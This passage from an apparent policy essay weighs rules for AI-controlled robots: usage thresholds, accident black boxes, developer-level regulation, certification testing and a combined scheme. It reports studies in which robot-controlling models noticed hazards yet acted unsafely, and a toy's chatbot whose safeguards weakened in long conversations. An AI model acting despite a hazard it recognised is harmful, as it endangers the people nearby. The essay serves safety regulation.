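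Companies could also split a fleet between subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Counting all the machines that run the same software would make this harder. Liu suggests usage records that outsiders can audit, and lighter duties for small trials.

Incidents are the best evidence of danger, but Heim and Koessler point out that a regulator who waits for them acts only after harm has happened. For a small fleet, the absence of incidents is weak evidence of safety. To be 95% confident that a robot injures someone less than once per million hours of operation, a regulator would need to see about three million hours without an injury. A fleet of 1,500 robots would take a year to reach that total.

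More detailed records would help a regulator learn from each event. Perlo and colleagues want robots to carry "black boxes" that store what the sensors detected and, if possible, the system's reasoning in the minutes before an accident. Alt's results suggest the reasoning would be valuable. In 55% of the unsafe episodes with closed-loop control, the model had flagged the hazard before acting, and in 32% it hadn't mentioned it at all. A model that flags a hazard and acts anyway needs better training or a block on the action, while one that doesn't mention the hazard may need better perception. A household robot's black box would also record the people who live there, which would reduce their privacy.

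### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that a company is a more durable target than a model because its identity changes more slowly. The frontier moves quickly, and methods such as training models to reason keep changing what is important about a model.

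The trigger could be yearly spending on AI research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that the vetoed SB 1047 set a threshold of $100 million on the cost of training a model. Yearly spending would be harder to avoid, because a company couldn't reduce it by dividing the same work among several smaller models.

A threshold of $1 billion a year, including affiliates, would cover Google's ER 2 and, through Alphabet, Waymo. OpenAI would have duties for the model inside Kumma, but FoloToy would not. The rule could also cover a frontier developer's small action models, which California's SB 53 exempts.

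It would not cover the university groups that developed OpenVLA and Swift. A start-up could release an exact copy of one of Nvidia's robot models without any of the duties Nvidia would have. Supporters can reply, much as Heim and Koessler do for compute thresholds, that product law should deal with the start-up's robot.

### Certification before deployment

Perlo and colleagues would go further and require embodied AI to pass a safety evaluation before the public can use it. The manufacturer would publish a "model card" describing the training data, the test results, the safety measures and the settings the robot is built for. Authorities could audit manufacturers to enforce these rules. The requirements would vary with the risk, so an autonomous limousine would face different tests from a toy.

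They leave open who would do the testing, suggesting either a national laboratory within an AI safety institute or private companies. They doubt that existing consumer-safety laboratories, which check things like materials and locks, could evaluate a robot's AI. That seems right, but an AI safety institute's staff might be good at testing whether a planner ignores a warning and have no idea how to measure a humanoid's fall. The EU's notified bodies are closer to having the mechanical skills. A sensible arrangement would be for an institute to design and check the tests of the model, and for accredited laboratories to run them on the finished robot along with the mechanical tests. The manufacturer could pay, as long as it couldn't choose which results to submit.

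The number of trials is a harder problem. Leet and colleagues ran each task 20 times per model. If a robot behaves safely in all 20, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, a laboratory would need about 3,000 clean trials of the same task. At Leet and colleagues' pace of 80 trials in three to eight hours, that would take 110 to 300 hours. A company could run that many trials for a few important tasks, but not for everything a household robot might do, and not after each update. Simulation would be cheaper, but in the joint-control trials Sun and colleagues found refusal rates of 31% in simulation and 41% on the real robot.

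Perlo and colleagues recognise that exhaustive testing is impractical for machines that work in changing surroundings, and that developers increasingly rely on statistical evidence. They also worry about holding back useful products. A certificate would therefore be most valuable for a few serious hazards, such as a robot failing to stop for a person, though it couldn't guarantee that the robot would be safe in somebody's kitchen.

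### A combined scheme

Several triggers together could cover more than any one of them. Consider a scheme with three parts:

- The developer of a base model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must test how it controls several common robots before releasing it.
- The developer must give the results, the known weaknesses and notice of later changes to any company that builds the model into a product.
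- A product is covered if it can injure someone by moving, protects people from injury, or talks with children. Its maker must test that function before the first sale. Once 1,000 units share the same software, the maker must also report injuries, release updates in stages and pay for an independent test.

The EU already has the compute threshold and some documentation duties. The middle part resembles Liu's principle that responsibility should follow control along the supply chain. Liu also suggests recording which robots use each model version, much as software companies list the components in their programs.

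Suppose a robot maker builds a household humanoid with a frontier planner and a small action model. The planner's developer finds that the planner often puts pressurised cans on a hot hob, and tells the robot maker. The robot maker blocks the robot from placing anything on a hob that is switched on, then repeats the test on the robot itself. Neither company could have done this as well alone, because the developer didn't know how the robot would be used and the robot maker might never have thought of the cans.

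After selling 1,000 robots, the company sends an update to 50 of them first. If each works 40 hours a week, they accumulate 2,000 hours in the first week. A fault that injures someone every 1,000 hours would probably show up in that time, after about two injuries instead of the 40 the whole fleet would have caused. But one that injures someone every million hours would almost certainly go unnoticed and reach every robot.

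The scheme would also have helped with Kumma. OpenAI would have had to warn FoloToy that the model's safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and FoloToy would have had to test such conversations before selling any bears. Switching to a small model would have removed OpenAI's duties but not FoloToy's. For Waymo, the scheme would add little to the rules that already apply to cars.

It would fail for a home-built copy of Swift. The builder uses no large base model, sells nothing and operates only one drone, so only aviation and criminal law would apply. It would partly fail for OpenVLA. A company that sold a robot running OpenVLA would have to test the robot, but the universities that released the model would not have to tell the company anything.

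The worst gap concerns freely downloadable models, the ones that became so much less safe in Alt's study when they controlled a robot. Qwen3.8-27B was the least safe of the six in every setting. If it has 27 billion parameters, as its name suggests, it would have needed about 62 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, so it may well be below the threshold. Its developer would then have no duty to test it on robots or warn anyone. Even if the model were above the threshold, the developer couldn't withdraw it from a careless robot maker, as OpenAI did with FoloToy, or necessarily know that the robot maker existed. The robot maker would be left to find the weakness itself, and it may have chosen a free model because it had little money for testing.
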